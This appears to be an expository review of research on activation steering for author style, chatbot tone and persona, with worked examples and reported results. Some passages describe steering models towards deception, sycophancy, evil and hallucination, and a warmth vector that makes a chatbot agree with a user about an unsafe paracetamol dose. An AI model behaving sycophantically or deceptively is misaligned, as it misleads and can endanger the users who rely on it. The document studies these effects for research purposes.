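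The best embedding depends on the purpose. Rivera Soto and colleagues compared 40 models and found that LUAR was far better than StyleDistance at finding authors in a large collection (78 against 50 out of 100), but far worse at ignoring content (11 against 44). They also tested how well models could tell whether two texts had the same author, where chance is 50. One version of LUAR scored 87 when topic could help and 61 when it could not, while Wegmann and colleagues' embedding scored 79 and 66. An embedding that ignores content is better for judging a rewrite, because otherwise a chatbot could score higher on style by bringing up the pharmacist's favourite topics.

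### Steering towards one author

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) imitate an author by editing a language model's activations. They divide style into seven aspects, whereas earlier methods used a single steering vector for a person's whole style. The aspects are tone, vocabulary, perspective, structure, syntax, figurative language, and surface features such as capitals and emojis.

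Suppose the sample of the pharmacist's writing is "Morning all! I've got the flu jabs in, so come and see me before the rush." For each aspect of her style, a language model rewrites the sample four times with the opposite quality while trying to keep everything else the same. To change the perspective, it might write, "The pharmacist has the flu jabs in, so patients should see her before the rush." The researchers average the model's activations over all the tokens in each text, then subtract each rewrite's average from the original's. Both texts are about flu jabs, so the content should largely cancel out, leaving a direction for the pharmacist's way of writing. They average the four differences for each aspect, then merge these averages into one vector.

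A plain average would lose information wherever the aspects disagree. Suppose the direction for tone is $(3, 4)$ and the one for structure is $(4, -3)$. Their average is $(3.5, 0.5)$, so the second entry has almost vanished, although it is large in both. Tran and colleagues use a weighted sum instead:

$$s=\sum_k (R_k + A_k)\odot s_k.$$

Here $s_k$ is the direction for aspect $k$, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. $R_k$ is the aspect's share of the total size of each entry, and $A_k$ measures how closely $s_k$ agrees with the other directions. The two directions in the example are perpendicular, so $A_k$ is zero. In the first entry, tone gets a weight of 3/7 and structure 4/7, and in the second the weights are reversed. The result is about $(3.57, 1)$. The second entry has doubled, while the first has hardly changed.

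The method adds the merged vector to the model's activations while it rewrites a text, and chooses the strength separately for each text. It raises the strength until the output breaks down, for example by repeating itself, then lowers it and searches nearby for the best value. When every text got the same strength, style similarity peaked at a moderate strength, and beyond that both style and meaning got worse. Tuning the strength for each text gave a higher style score than the best fixed strength (0.48 against 0.41) but preserved less of the meaning (0.69 against 0.76).

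### How separate the aspects are

Tran and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score how much each of six aspects had changed in the rewrites, to check whether only the intended one had. The intended aspect had changed most in 98.5 percent of the rewrites for vocabulary, 93.5 percent for tone and 87 percent for syntax, but in only 63.5 percent for perspective, 50.5 percent for figurative language and 25.5 percent for structure. A writer can replace "jabs" with "vaccinations" without changing the rest of the sentence, but moving the pharmacist's message into the third person also makes it more distant, and the greeting no longer fits. Structure may have scored low partly because the instructions allowed the model to change sentence length and transitions as well as the order of ideas.

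Isolating an aspect cleanly did not make it more useful for steering. When the researchers steered with one aspect at a time, vocabulary gave a style score of 0.31, structure 0.40, and figurative language 0.46, the highest. Perhaps a rewrite that changes several things at once captures more of what is distinctive about an author. The final method merges figurative language, tone, perspective and structure, and leaves out vocabulary. It scored 0.485, only slightly above figurative language alone, while a plain average of the same four aspects scored 0.44.

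All the directions for an author shared a large common part. When the researchers removed this shared core, the remainders pointed in opposing directions for 60 percent of the pairs of aspects. Some of this conflict is inevitable. The numbers 5, 6 and 7 are all positive, but subtracting their average leaves −1, 0 and 1. Steering with the remainders gives better evidence that they matter. The core alone gave a style score of 0.27. Adding the merged remainders raised it to 0.34, and subtracting them instead lowered it to 0.15.

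It is less clear that the core represents the author. Every direction is the difference between a person's writing and a language model's rewrite of it, so the core could partly be whatever distinguishes human writing from that model's. Tran and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the analysis with rewrites from other models.

### Copied wording and changed length

The main experiments used Reddit comments, tweets and longer pieces of writing. The table gives the Reddit results with Qwen3-4B as the language model. StyleCAV is Wegmann and colleagues' embedding. Meaning is the similarity between the rewrite and the source text according to SBERT, an embedding of meaning. Copying is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the author's sample reappears in the same order. Length is the rewrite's length divided by the source's.

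| Method | LUAR | StyleCAV | StyleDistance | Meaning | Copying | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the author's sample | 0.770 | 0.737 | 0.894 | 0.607 | 0.411 | 14.26 |
| Single steering vector | 0.660 | 0.655 | 0.862 | 0.770 | 0.045 | 1.58 |
| TinyStyler | 0.648 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.735 | 0.068 | 4.40 |
| Merged aspects | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.873 | 0.821 | 0.044 | 1.26 |

The prompt would be the best method overall on the style columns alone, but it achieved its style scores by copying the pharmacist's sentences. Copying also repeats her claims, so a chatbot asked about paracetamol might tell the patient to come in for a flu jab. Tran and colleagues therefore set the prompt's scores aside.

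TinyStyler, a smaller model trained specifically for this task, copied little but changed the length a great deal. On average, its rewrites were 4.4 times as long as the source for Reddit comments, 2.3 times as long for tweets, and 0.3 times as long for the longer pieces. A longer text gives an embedding more evidence of style. If the pharmacist often uses exclamation marks, a five-sentence reply has more room for them than a one-sentence reply. TinyStyler also takes Wegmann and colleagues' embedding as an input, so it may have an advantage on StyleCAV, much as an image system can when its own encoder is used to score it. We can't tell from these scores how much of its lead on StyleCAV reflects better imitation.

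The merged aspects improved on the single vector in every column of the table. However, the three style embeddings are not independent measures. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) compared six such embeddings, including LUAR and StyleDistance, and found that they overlap strongly in what they capture. The advantage also depended on the model and the task. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the merged aspects matched the style of tweets better than the single vector but preserved less of the meaning (0.55 against 0.70). On longer pieces with Qwen, a prompt that first described the author's register preserved more of the meaning (0.93 against 0.86) but matched the style less well.

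Human judges compared the merged aspects with TinyStyler on 70 Reddit comments, which the researchers had chosen from the shortest examples to save reading time. The judges preferred the merged aspects in 114 of 210 judgments and TinyStyler in 71, with 25 ties. GPT-4.1, asked only about style, preferred the merged aspects on all three tasks, most strongly for the longer pieces, where TinyStyler had cut most of the text. When the target was just formal or informal writing, the two systems were nearly tied, at 50 and 45 percent. Separate aspects seem to help most when a style combines several of them.

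A good average can hide a serious loss of content. In one of Tran and colleagues' examples, a football fan argues that Wayne Rooney is not for sale because his manager, José Mourinho, clearly still has a role for him. The rewrite reads "you're assuming roonee is on the market lol no u r soooo wrong". It matches the target author's style and keeps the disagreement, but it drops the reason. A health chatbot that rewrote "Don't take any more, because you've already had 4 grams today" in the same way would keep the warning but omit the dose.

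## Steering tone and persona by editing activations

The steering vectors that Tran and colleagues used to imitate an author can also change the tone of a chatbot's own answers. These answers have no source text to compare them with, so a developer who wants to check that a vector preserved the content has to generate the answer both with and without it.

### From contrast pairs to a vector

The developer starts with contrast pairs, here warm and neutral answers to the same questions. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) took its pairs from multiple-choice questions, matching an answer that showed a behaviour with one that did not. Izawa and colleagues had the model write the answers. For each persona, they prepared five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair encouraged the trait and the other discouraged it. They asked the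 model 20 questions under each prompt, which produced 200 answers.

The model next processes every answer while the developer records its activations at one layer, $\ell$. Izawa and colleagues average over all the tokens of an answer, whereas Rimsky and colleagues used only the token that gave the chosen option. If $T$ is the set of warm answers, $N$ the set of neutral ones and $h_\ell(x)$ the recorded activation for answer $x$, the steering vector is the difference in means:

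$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x\in T}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}h_\ell(x).$$

When the chatbot writes a new answer, the software adds this vector to the residual stream at every token, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell+\alpha v_\ell.$$

Rimsky and colleagues subtracted a sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B by applying it with a strength of −2, and the model told a user who loved desserts that it could not recommend a diet of only desserts.

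Researchers mostly choose the layer by trial and error. Izawa and colleagues began with the layers recommended by an earlier study, which had tried every fourth layer. The strength also needs trial and error. It has no common scale, because its effect depends on the length of the vector and on how many places receive it. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, added vectors at all layers and recommend a strength of about 0.15, while Izawa and colleagues used strengths of up to 14 on a few attention heads.

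The examples can come from a different model than the one the developer wants to steer. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) extracts a vector for an unsafe persona from a model fine-tuned to be unsafe, then adds it to the original model. The examples also don't have to be pairs. Diallo and colleagues used about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion, and subtracted the average for the other categories from the average for the target emotion. This avoids the need to write pairs, but the content no longer cancels out. If the angry comments are more often about politics than the joyful ones, the anger vector may include some politics.

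### What else the vector contains

Suppose that a layer had only two entries, one for warmth and one for agreement with the user. The warm examples average $(0.9, 0.6)$ and the neutral ones $(0.1, 0.2)$, because the people who wrote the warm answers also tended to agree. The vector is then

$$(0.9,\,0.6)-(0.1,\,0.2)=(0.8,\,0.4).$$

With $\alpha=2$, the edit adds $(1.6, 0.8)$. The developer wanted the 1.6 of warmth, but she also gets 0.8 of agreement, so the model becomes more likely to agree with a user who thinks 6 grams of paracetamol is fine.

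To prevent this, she can add warm answers that kindly contradict the user until the warm set agrees no more often than the neutral set. Both sets then average 0.2 for agreement, the vector becomes $(0.8, 0)$, and doubling it adds only warmth. But later layers process the edited activations, and if the model has learned that warm speakers usually agree, those layers may turn the added warmth into agreement anyway.

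A real layer has thousands of entries, and none is labelled "agreement", so the developer has to look for imbalances in the examples. In Izawa and colleagues' prompts for humour, for example, one humorous prompt makes it the model's main goal to "amuse the user rather than just provide information", while its neutral counterpart asks for clear, factual information. Another humorous prompt accepts less efficient answers for the sake of a joke. The resulting vector may therefore point away from information as well as towards jokes. A developer who wanted a funny chatbot that still gave the dose would have to rewrite those prompts.

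### When the text falls apart

Even a well-made vector damages the text if it is applied too strongly. Diallo and colleagues had 190 people rate answers from a Llama 3 model for six emotions and for ease of understanding, on scales from 0 to 7. As the strength rose from 0 to 0.35, answers steered towards fear went from an average fear rating of 0.85 to 4.80, and answers steered towards disgust went from an average disgust rating of 0.75 to 4.86. Ratings for anger and sadness rose less, and ratings for surprise did not rise. The answers stayed about as easy to understand up to a strength of roughly 0.15, then became harder to understand. The researchers left out strengths above 0.35 because the text often stopped making sense.

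Izawa and colleagues measured this decline with a coherency score, for which GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 (not valid English) to 100 (clear, with no signs of confusion). In one example, they gave Qwen2.5-7B a humorous system prompt, asked it how to recycle household items, and added the humour vector at increasing strengths.

| Strength | Humour score | Coherency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
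| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

Without the vector, the answer joked about old friends from kindergarten but still told the user to rinse and squash plastic bottles and to take batteries to a collection point. At a strength of 1.0, the answer rambled about Bruce Willis and no longer mentioned batteries. At 2.0, it was largely the word "like". Adding the vector at 1.0 raised humour by three points and lowered coherency by 33, so a developer who already had a humorous system prompt would have done better to leave the vector out.

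Across all six personas and both main models, text deteriorated sooner and faster when the researchers amplified a trait than when they suppressed one. They suggest that amplification pushes activations into ranges the model rarely produces by itself, while suppression moves them back towards those of its ordinary answers.

The usual tests of a model's abilities did not reliably detect the problem. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.5 percent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. This is probably because a multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, which leaves no room to ramble. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, did fall, but only at higher strengths than coherency did. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered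 model, did not reliably track the decline either. Rimsky and colleagues had reported in 2024 that their method "minimally reduces capabilities", but test scores can hold steady while the answers that users read get worse.

An automatic check on style can fail in the same way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers models between obeying the developer and obeying the user when their instructions conflict. In one case involving verb tense, a steering strength of 5 produced an answer that passed the automatic check but drifted into phrases such as "you have long since stopped" instead of answering the question. Lower strengths produced faithful answers in the present tense.

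### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues make the strongest case for clean control in their attempt to prevent the collapse. Facts and persona mix in the residual stream, so a steering vector computed there also captures unrelated differences, and raising its strength amplifies those too. They therefore wanted to steer where the persona enters the stream.

To find that place, they computed a persona vector for the output of every attention and processing block and for the stream itself, then compared the directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, the persona's direction in the stream changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply when the attention block in layer 20 added its output, and then stayed almost constant to the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same thing happened at layer 14. With ordinary text, Llama's activations showed no such turn at that layer and Qwen's showed a weaker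 one, so the turn did not simply reflect how these models process text. When they steered the output of each block separately, only those attention blocks produced a large increase in the trait, which confirmed the location. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, for which the effective block was in layer 19.

An attention block adds together the outputs of its heads, so its persona vector is also a sum, $v=\sum_i v_i$, with one term for each head. The researchers scored head $i$ by multiplying its term by the total, entry by entry, and adding up the products:

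$$s_i=\langle v_i, v\rangle.$$

Suppose three heads contribute $(3,3)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The total is $(4,3)$, and the heads' scores are 21, 8 and −4. The scores add up to 25, the squared length of the total, so each score is that head's share of the vector. The first head accounts for most of the total, and the third subtracts from it.

In Llama, the same three heads had high scores for all six personas, which ranged from evil and sycophantic to humorous and passionate. In Qwen, three heads in layer 20 also stood out for every persona, though for hallucination the researchers steered three others in layer 19. The overlap is surprising because malicious and humorous responses have little content in common. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the heads control style and persona in general, and call them Style Modulation Heads.

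They tested this by setting the outputs of the three heads to zero under system prompts that specified a persona, then doing the same to high-scoring heads in two other layers. The trait scores fell sharply, while zeroing random heads had no such effect. Coherency and MMLU scores stayed stable, and instruction following did not fall when they zeroed the heads in layer 20. So the model could apparently lose much of its ability to adopt a persona while keeping its other abilities.

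Part of this result may have another explanation. The persona in this test came from the system prompt, and the three heads may simply have been carrying that request to the answer. But steering the heads also produced the traits under neutral prompts, which contained no such request. Whatever the heads normally do, their output evidently causes later parts of the model to change the persona.

In their main comparison, Izawa and colleagues tested each model under 12 conditions, either amplifying one of six personas from a neutral prompt or suppressing it under a prompt that asked for it. They calculated how much control each possible place for adding the vector allowed, on average, while coherency stayed at 80 or above. The three heads gave the best result in 11 of the 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama. They came second in the other three Llama conditions, which amplified evil,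 sycophancy and hallucination. When the researchers amplified humour in Qwen, the heads gave an average humour score of 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the usual place in the residual stream.

The researchers also tried steering the heads that work against the persona, hoping that these heads keep the text coherent by limiting excess style. Including them usually made the result worse, and Qwen's humour score fell to 41.1.

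### How much the heads protect

This is good evidence that a developer can change a persona without ruining the prose. It is weaker evidence that the claims stay the same, because the judge was told to ignore correctness when scoring coherency, so a completely wrong answer could still score 100. In one post supporting a local bookshop, the unsteered version mentioned "our beloved local bookstore". With the passion vector at a strength of 1.0, the post called the shop "Book Nook" and still scored 91.9 for coherency. A health chatbot's answer could also get a perfect coherency score while giving the wrong dose.

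Three people checked the judge by choosing the more coherent of two answers, and they agreed with it 91.7 percent of the time. Each pair had one answer that had scored above 80 and one that had scored between 10 and 30, so the check provides little evidence about how well the judge detects smaller differences.

The tests of knowledge and instruction following do bear on content. When the researchers suppressed a trait, steering the heads preserved both abilities better than any other method. When they amplified harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes preserved them better. In their full results, the researchers describe this as the general pattern for amplification, not only for harmful traits. They suggest that harmful answers are more than a matter of style, and depend on parts of the model that also handle facts and instructions.

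The function was also less concentrated in larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, steering worked well at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it worked at three layers, and the best one depended on the trait. Both models still had a few heads with a large influence, and Gemma's text stayed coherent even when its trait scores were highest. Izawa and colleagues think that a larger model has room to spread the function out, but these two models also differ from the smaller ones in design, so size may not be the reason. Even the largest of the four is small by current standards, so these results don't show that three heads control the persona of a leading commercial chatbot.

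### Building the style into the weights

A steering vector needs software that edits the activations at every token. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, change the model's weights once instead, so the edited model runs like any other. They record activations for 10,000 harmless instructions with and without a system prompt that asks for the style, average the differences, and rescale the result to length 1. If $r$ is this direction and $W$ is a table of weights that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

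$$W'=W\pm\alpha\, r r^{\top}W.$$

Suppose a block's original output is $(0.5, 0.3)$, where the first entry represents warmth and $r=(1,0)$. With a plus sign and $\alpha=1.2$, the output becomes $(1.1, 0.3)$. The part along $r$ grows by a factor of 2.2 and the rest stays the same. With a minus sign and $\alpha=1$, the warmth entry would be zero.

Unlike adding a vector, this edit only rescales what is already there. A block that outputs no warmth still outputs none, and by the same formula, one that outputs $-0.5$, or coldness, now outputs $-1.1$. So the method depends on what the model already tends to do. Xu and Sheng could make models happy, sad, concise or poetic, but when they tried to create a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a prompt brought out. The style also disappeared when the model refused a harmful request,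 leaving only the standard short refusal.

They tested eight styles on Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 10 and separately judged whether it showed the style.

| Method | Rating | Answers in the style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.89 | 0% |
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edited weights | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edited weights, then fine-tuning | 7.95 | 96% |

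Xu and Sheng's claim that editing achieves much higher adherence than a system prompt holds for mixed styles but not for single ones, where their own figures show the system prompt doing better. A system prompt for a mixed style succeeded 75 percent of the time, while adding the directions for pessimistic and poetic together succeeded 95 percent.

The edit barely affected general knowledge, as Llama's MMLU score fell from 69.2 to 68.8. But its score fell more on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Llama dropped from 59.1 to 55.6 and Qwen2.5-7B from 60.2 to 56.8. The researchers suggest that the edited models are slightly more likely to make confident statements without verifying them. An edited health chatbot would still give the correct maximum dose of paracetamol, but it might be more likely to repeat a popular myth about fevers.

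### Protecting the truth separately

In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering* (2025), Shen, Sun and colleagues studied this loss of truthfulness directly. They asked a model steered towards Shakespearean English which birds can add numbers as well as humans. Its reply began "N neth erst been documented" and was so garbled that a reader could hardly tell whether it said birds can add. They counted the reply as untruthful.

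They looked for the cause in the attention heads. For each head, they computed one direction from answers that differed in style and another from answers that differed in truthfulness. Directions from different heads were nearly perpendicular, so changing style in one head should not disturb truthfulness in another. But some heads were sensitive to both style and truthfulness, and in those heads the two directions overlapped more. Izawa and colleagues' account of style heads that do not affect facts may therefore not apply to every style or model.

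In the shared heads, Shen and colleagues remove the style from the truth directions. If the columns of $V_s$ are the main style directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, and the rows of $\Delta A_t$ are the differences between truthful and untruthful answers, they compute

$$\widetilde{\Delta A_t}=\Delta A_t\,(I-V_sV_s^{\top})$$

and take the truth directions from the result. They then steer towards both the style and the truth, and adjust the strength at each token according to how far the activation is from the target.

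For example, suppose the style direction is $(1,0)$ and the truth direction is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, so that they partly oppose each other. Adding one unit of style lowers truthfulness by 0.6. Adding 0.6 of the truth direction restores it, but the combined shift is then $(0.64, 0.48)$, which loses more than a third of the style. Removing the style component from the truth direction leaves $(0, 0.8)$. Adding about 0.94 of this vector instead gives a combined shift of $(1, 0.75)$, which restores truthfulness and keeps all of the style.

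In this example, the style edit does just as much damage as before. The method makes the damage easier to repair but does not prevent it, so it works only if the developer knows what needs repairing and has examples of it. Shen and colleagues took their truth directions from TruthfulQA and tested on the same benchmark, so a chatbot steered this way might avoid common misconceptions and still get a dose wrong.

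With the Shakespearean style, 38.9 percent of the answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 33.3 percent for the next-best method and 13.9 percent for Rimsky and colleagues' method. All the scores in this comparison are multiples of 1/72, which suggests that the test had 72 questions and the lead was four answers. The lead was larger for the style of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, where the method scored 50.0 percent and a competing method that imposed the style about as well scored 30.6 percent. The 50.0 percent score fell to 31.9 percent when the method did not separate style from truth. The comparison does not include the unsteered model, so we know that this method loses less truthfulness than the other methods but not how much it loses.

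### Cancelling the content with translations

A different way to protect content is to make sure that it never enters the vector. Translations are well suited to this, because translators already try to keep the content the same. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, wanted models to stop answering in the wrong language. They ran the same sentences through a model in many languages and averaged the activations for each language $l$ to get $v_l$. The average over all languages, $c$, represents what the translations have in common, and subtracting it leaves a vector for the language:

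$$c=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}v_l,\qquad r_l=v_l-c.$$

Suppose that the first entry represents the topic and the second the language, and that English averages $(5,1)$, German $(5,4)$ and Swahili $(5,1)$. The overall average is $(5,2)$, so the German vector is $(0,2)$ and the topic has disappeared. To get a German answer to a French question, the researchers add the German vector, subtract the French one, and rescale the difference before applying the strength:

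$$h'=h+\alpha\,\frac{r_{\text{German}}-r_{\text{French}}}{\lVert r_{\text{German}}-r_{\text{French}}\rVert}.$$

They do this at every layer, and in some settings they then rescale the activation to its original length to keep it within the range the model usually produces.

Llama 3.1's scores on MMLU changed by at most 0.4 points in each of five languages, but as in Izawa and colleagues' tests, the model only had to name the correct option. When it had to write an answer in the language of the question, its accuracy fell from 64.4 to 61.3 percent, compared with a fall to 52.8 percent under an earlier method of language steering. Qwen 2.5's accuracy rose slightly, from 61.8 to 62.7 percent.

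The effect was much larger when the question was in one language and the user asked for an answer in another. The share of lines that Llama wrote in the requested language rose from 33.1 to 93.7 percent, and its accuracy rose from 16.6 to 25.4 percent. Because correct answers in the wrong language were scored as incorrect, the rise in accuracy doesn't show whether the content stayed the same. In one example, a vector meant to change only the language also changed the answer. When asked in German to name the star closest to Earth and to answer in French, the unsteered model named Proxima Centauri, in German, while the steered model correctly named the Sun, in French.

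*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares content more directly. Moderate steering from English to Chinese made a model reason in Chinese on 98 percent of 200 science questions, and it got 80.5 percent of them right. This accuracy was significantly lower than without steering, but not significantly different from when the model was asked to use Chinese, so some of the loss may come from working in Chinese rather than from the edit. In a separate set of steered responses, 72.2 percent kept the original facts. Stronger steering could make the switch to Chinese more reliable, but it also changed the meaning more often and sometimes produced the same nonsense that Izawa and colleagues saw with humour.

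A developer could apply the method to tone by writing each answer in warm, cold, formal and playful versions and subtracting the average of all four from each. If every version stated the dose, it would cancel out. But anything the warm versions regularly left out, such as the word "adults" in the first paracetamol answer, would still affect the warmth vector.

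## Which traits can be steered, and which others move with them

A developer can compute a steering vector for anything she can find examples of, such as warmth, bullet points or sounding like Marie Curie, but some vectors work much better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours of five types on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed each vector as a difference in means at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the steered answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. For comparison, they also prompted the model with a description of each behaviour.

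| Type of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for the fifth type, style and format cues, varied widely. Steering could produce double spacing, but it was often worse than prompting at getting the model to follow capitalization rules.

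Bas and Novak explain the pattern by separating dispositions from knowledge. A disposition affects how the model says almost everything, so adding one direction at every token can strengthen it. To sound like Marie Curie, the model also has to bring up facts such as her work on radium at the right moment, and adding a "Curie" direction doesn't retrieve them. Xu and Sheng's failed attempt at an orchid botanist persona fits this explanation.

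The explanation holds better for public figures than for the other types. A separate experiment in the same paper tried steering strengths from 1 to 20. Archetypes and style cues reached the highest scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower and their scores fell sooner as the strength increased. Only public figures did worst in both experiments.

Steering also made the answers worse. Their relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49.3. A chatbot could score 90 for agreeableness while ignoring a question about paracetamol. Bas and Novak warn that the judge may also score caricatures higher than subtle, realistic expressions of a trait. They found that how strongly the positive and negative examples differed did not predict which vectors would work, with a correlation with success of −0.045.

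Some traits may seem impossible to steer partly because nobody has tried the right strength or layer. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, increased the strength of each personality vector step by step until the text stopped being fluent, then used the best setting they found. Their vectors beat an established personality prompt in 11 of 14 models, and combining the two beat either alone in 13. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), which used similar vectors, had found that prompting worked better.

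A vector also adds little when the model already shows the trait. In *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability before steering and 93.7 after, while its score for carelessness rose from 2.8 to 83.8. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found a similar pattern across 53 traits in two models. Seventeen of the traits describe how a clinician behaves, and a psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of these desirable and ten undesirable. Both models already showed six of the desirable traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, and none of the undesirable ones. Steering a health chatbot towards empathy may therefore gain little, while there is plenty of room to increase premature reassurance.

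### Writing preferences and new tasks

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing preferences, such as using similes or a formal tone, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the steering vectors from answers to general questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and tuned each vector's layer and strength while trying to keep coherence at 75 or above.

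In both models, the ten best preferences included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal and informal tone. The ten worst included rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and the third person. The researchers note that the successful preferences mostly resemble how models already write and affect the whole text. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector changes every token by the same amount. Some preferences worked in only one model, such as emojis in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

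The researchers then used the same vectors while the models wrote 125 summaries and 100 emails. Many preferences became weaker, especially in summaries, perhaps because a summary is usually impersonal. Headers and second-person narration transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. The scoring also changed, from GPT-4.1-mini on a 0 to 100 scale to GPT-4o on a −2 to 2 scale, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the task. Even so, a clinic that tuned a vector on general questions would need to test it again on discharge letters.

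### Steering towards several traits at once

A persona usually needs more than one trait. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two steering vectors, the average score for the two preferences fell by 16 to 40 points across all four methods they tried. In Qwen, applying both vectors at full strength reduced coherence to about 40. Scaling the vectors to equal length and averaging them kept coherence between 76 and 97, but one preference often dominated the other.

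Simple arithmetic explains some of this loss. If the vectors are perpendicular and each has length 1, the sum of two has length $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4, and the sum of four has length 2. Adding more vectors therefore makes the total edit larger, until the text breaks down. The average of four has length 0.5, which is safer, but each preference gets only a quarter of its original strength. In the tests with four preferences, most methods produced no sign of them on average, or even the opposite. Coherence rose as the researchers averaged more vectors, as this arithmetic would predict, and they suggest increasing the strength as more vectors are averaged.

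Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, applying both steering vectors at the highest strength they used. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, and one dominated in 67. In the other 40, both scores fell by more than 20 points compared with steering each trait alone. All 40 combined two traits that the model did not normally show, which might include sarcasm and hyperbole. Pairs that included a trait the model already showed never failed this way, perhaps because the vector for that trait moved the activations towards their usual range. The researchers did not compare these results with random vectors of the same length, so the 40 failures could reflect the size of the edit more than a conflict between the traits.

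A vector can also fail because an earlier edit has changed the activations it was designed for. In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) train each vector after the first on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted by varying amounts. They tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic (anxious and moody) and less agreeable at the same time, and had GPT-4 score each trait from 1 to 5.

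| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors trained separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors trained in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Training in sequence moved all three traits much further and did less damage to the text, although perplexity still rose by nearly half. The answers were single short sentences, so the method may work less well on longer answers. The researchers expect a limit to how many traits can be active at once, because the safe strength for each falls as more are added.

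### When one trait moves the others

The Big Five, a standard description of human personality, consists of extraversion, neuroticism, agreeableness, openness and conscientiousness. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026), Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered one trait at a time and measured all five. They used Llama 3 8B and a similar-sized Mistral model, with vectors based on texts labelled high or low in each trait. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to personality questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The shift is the score when steering towards the trait minus the score when steering away from it, so it can't exceed 4.

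The researchers then made the five vectors exactly perpendicular and repeated the test. The table shows the results for Llama, including the largest shift in any trait other than the intended one.

| Steered trait | Intended shift: original | Largest other shift: original | Intended shift: orthogonal | Largest other shift: orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
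| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

The side effects were about as large as the intended effects. Making the vectors orthogonal reduced the largest side effect only from 3.1 to 2.9 on average in Llama, and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral. Even with orthogonal vectors, steering Llama towards agreeableness also made it more open, conscientious and extraverted, and much less neurotic. A health chatbot steered this way might be kinder to the user who has taken 12 grams, but also sound less worried about the dose.

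Almost all the scores for each steered trait are multiples of 1/8, 1/9 or 1/10, which suggests that each score is an average of only eight to ten answers. A change from −3.5 to −3.0 could therefore be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain side effects of around 3 points across many traits.

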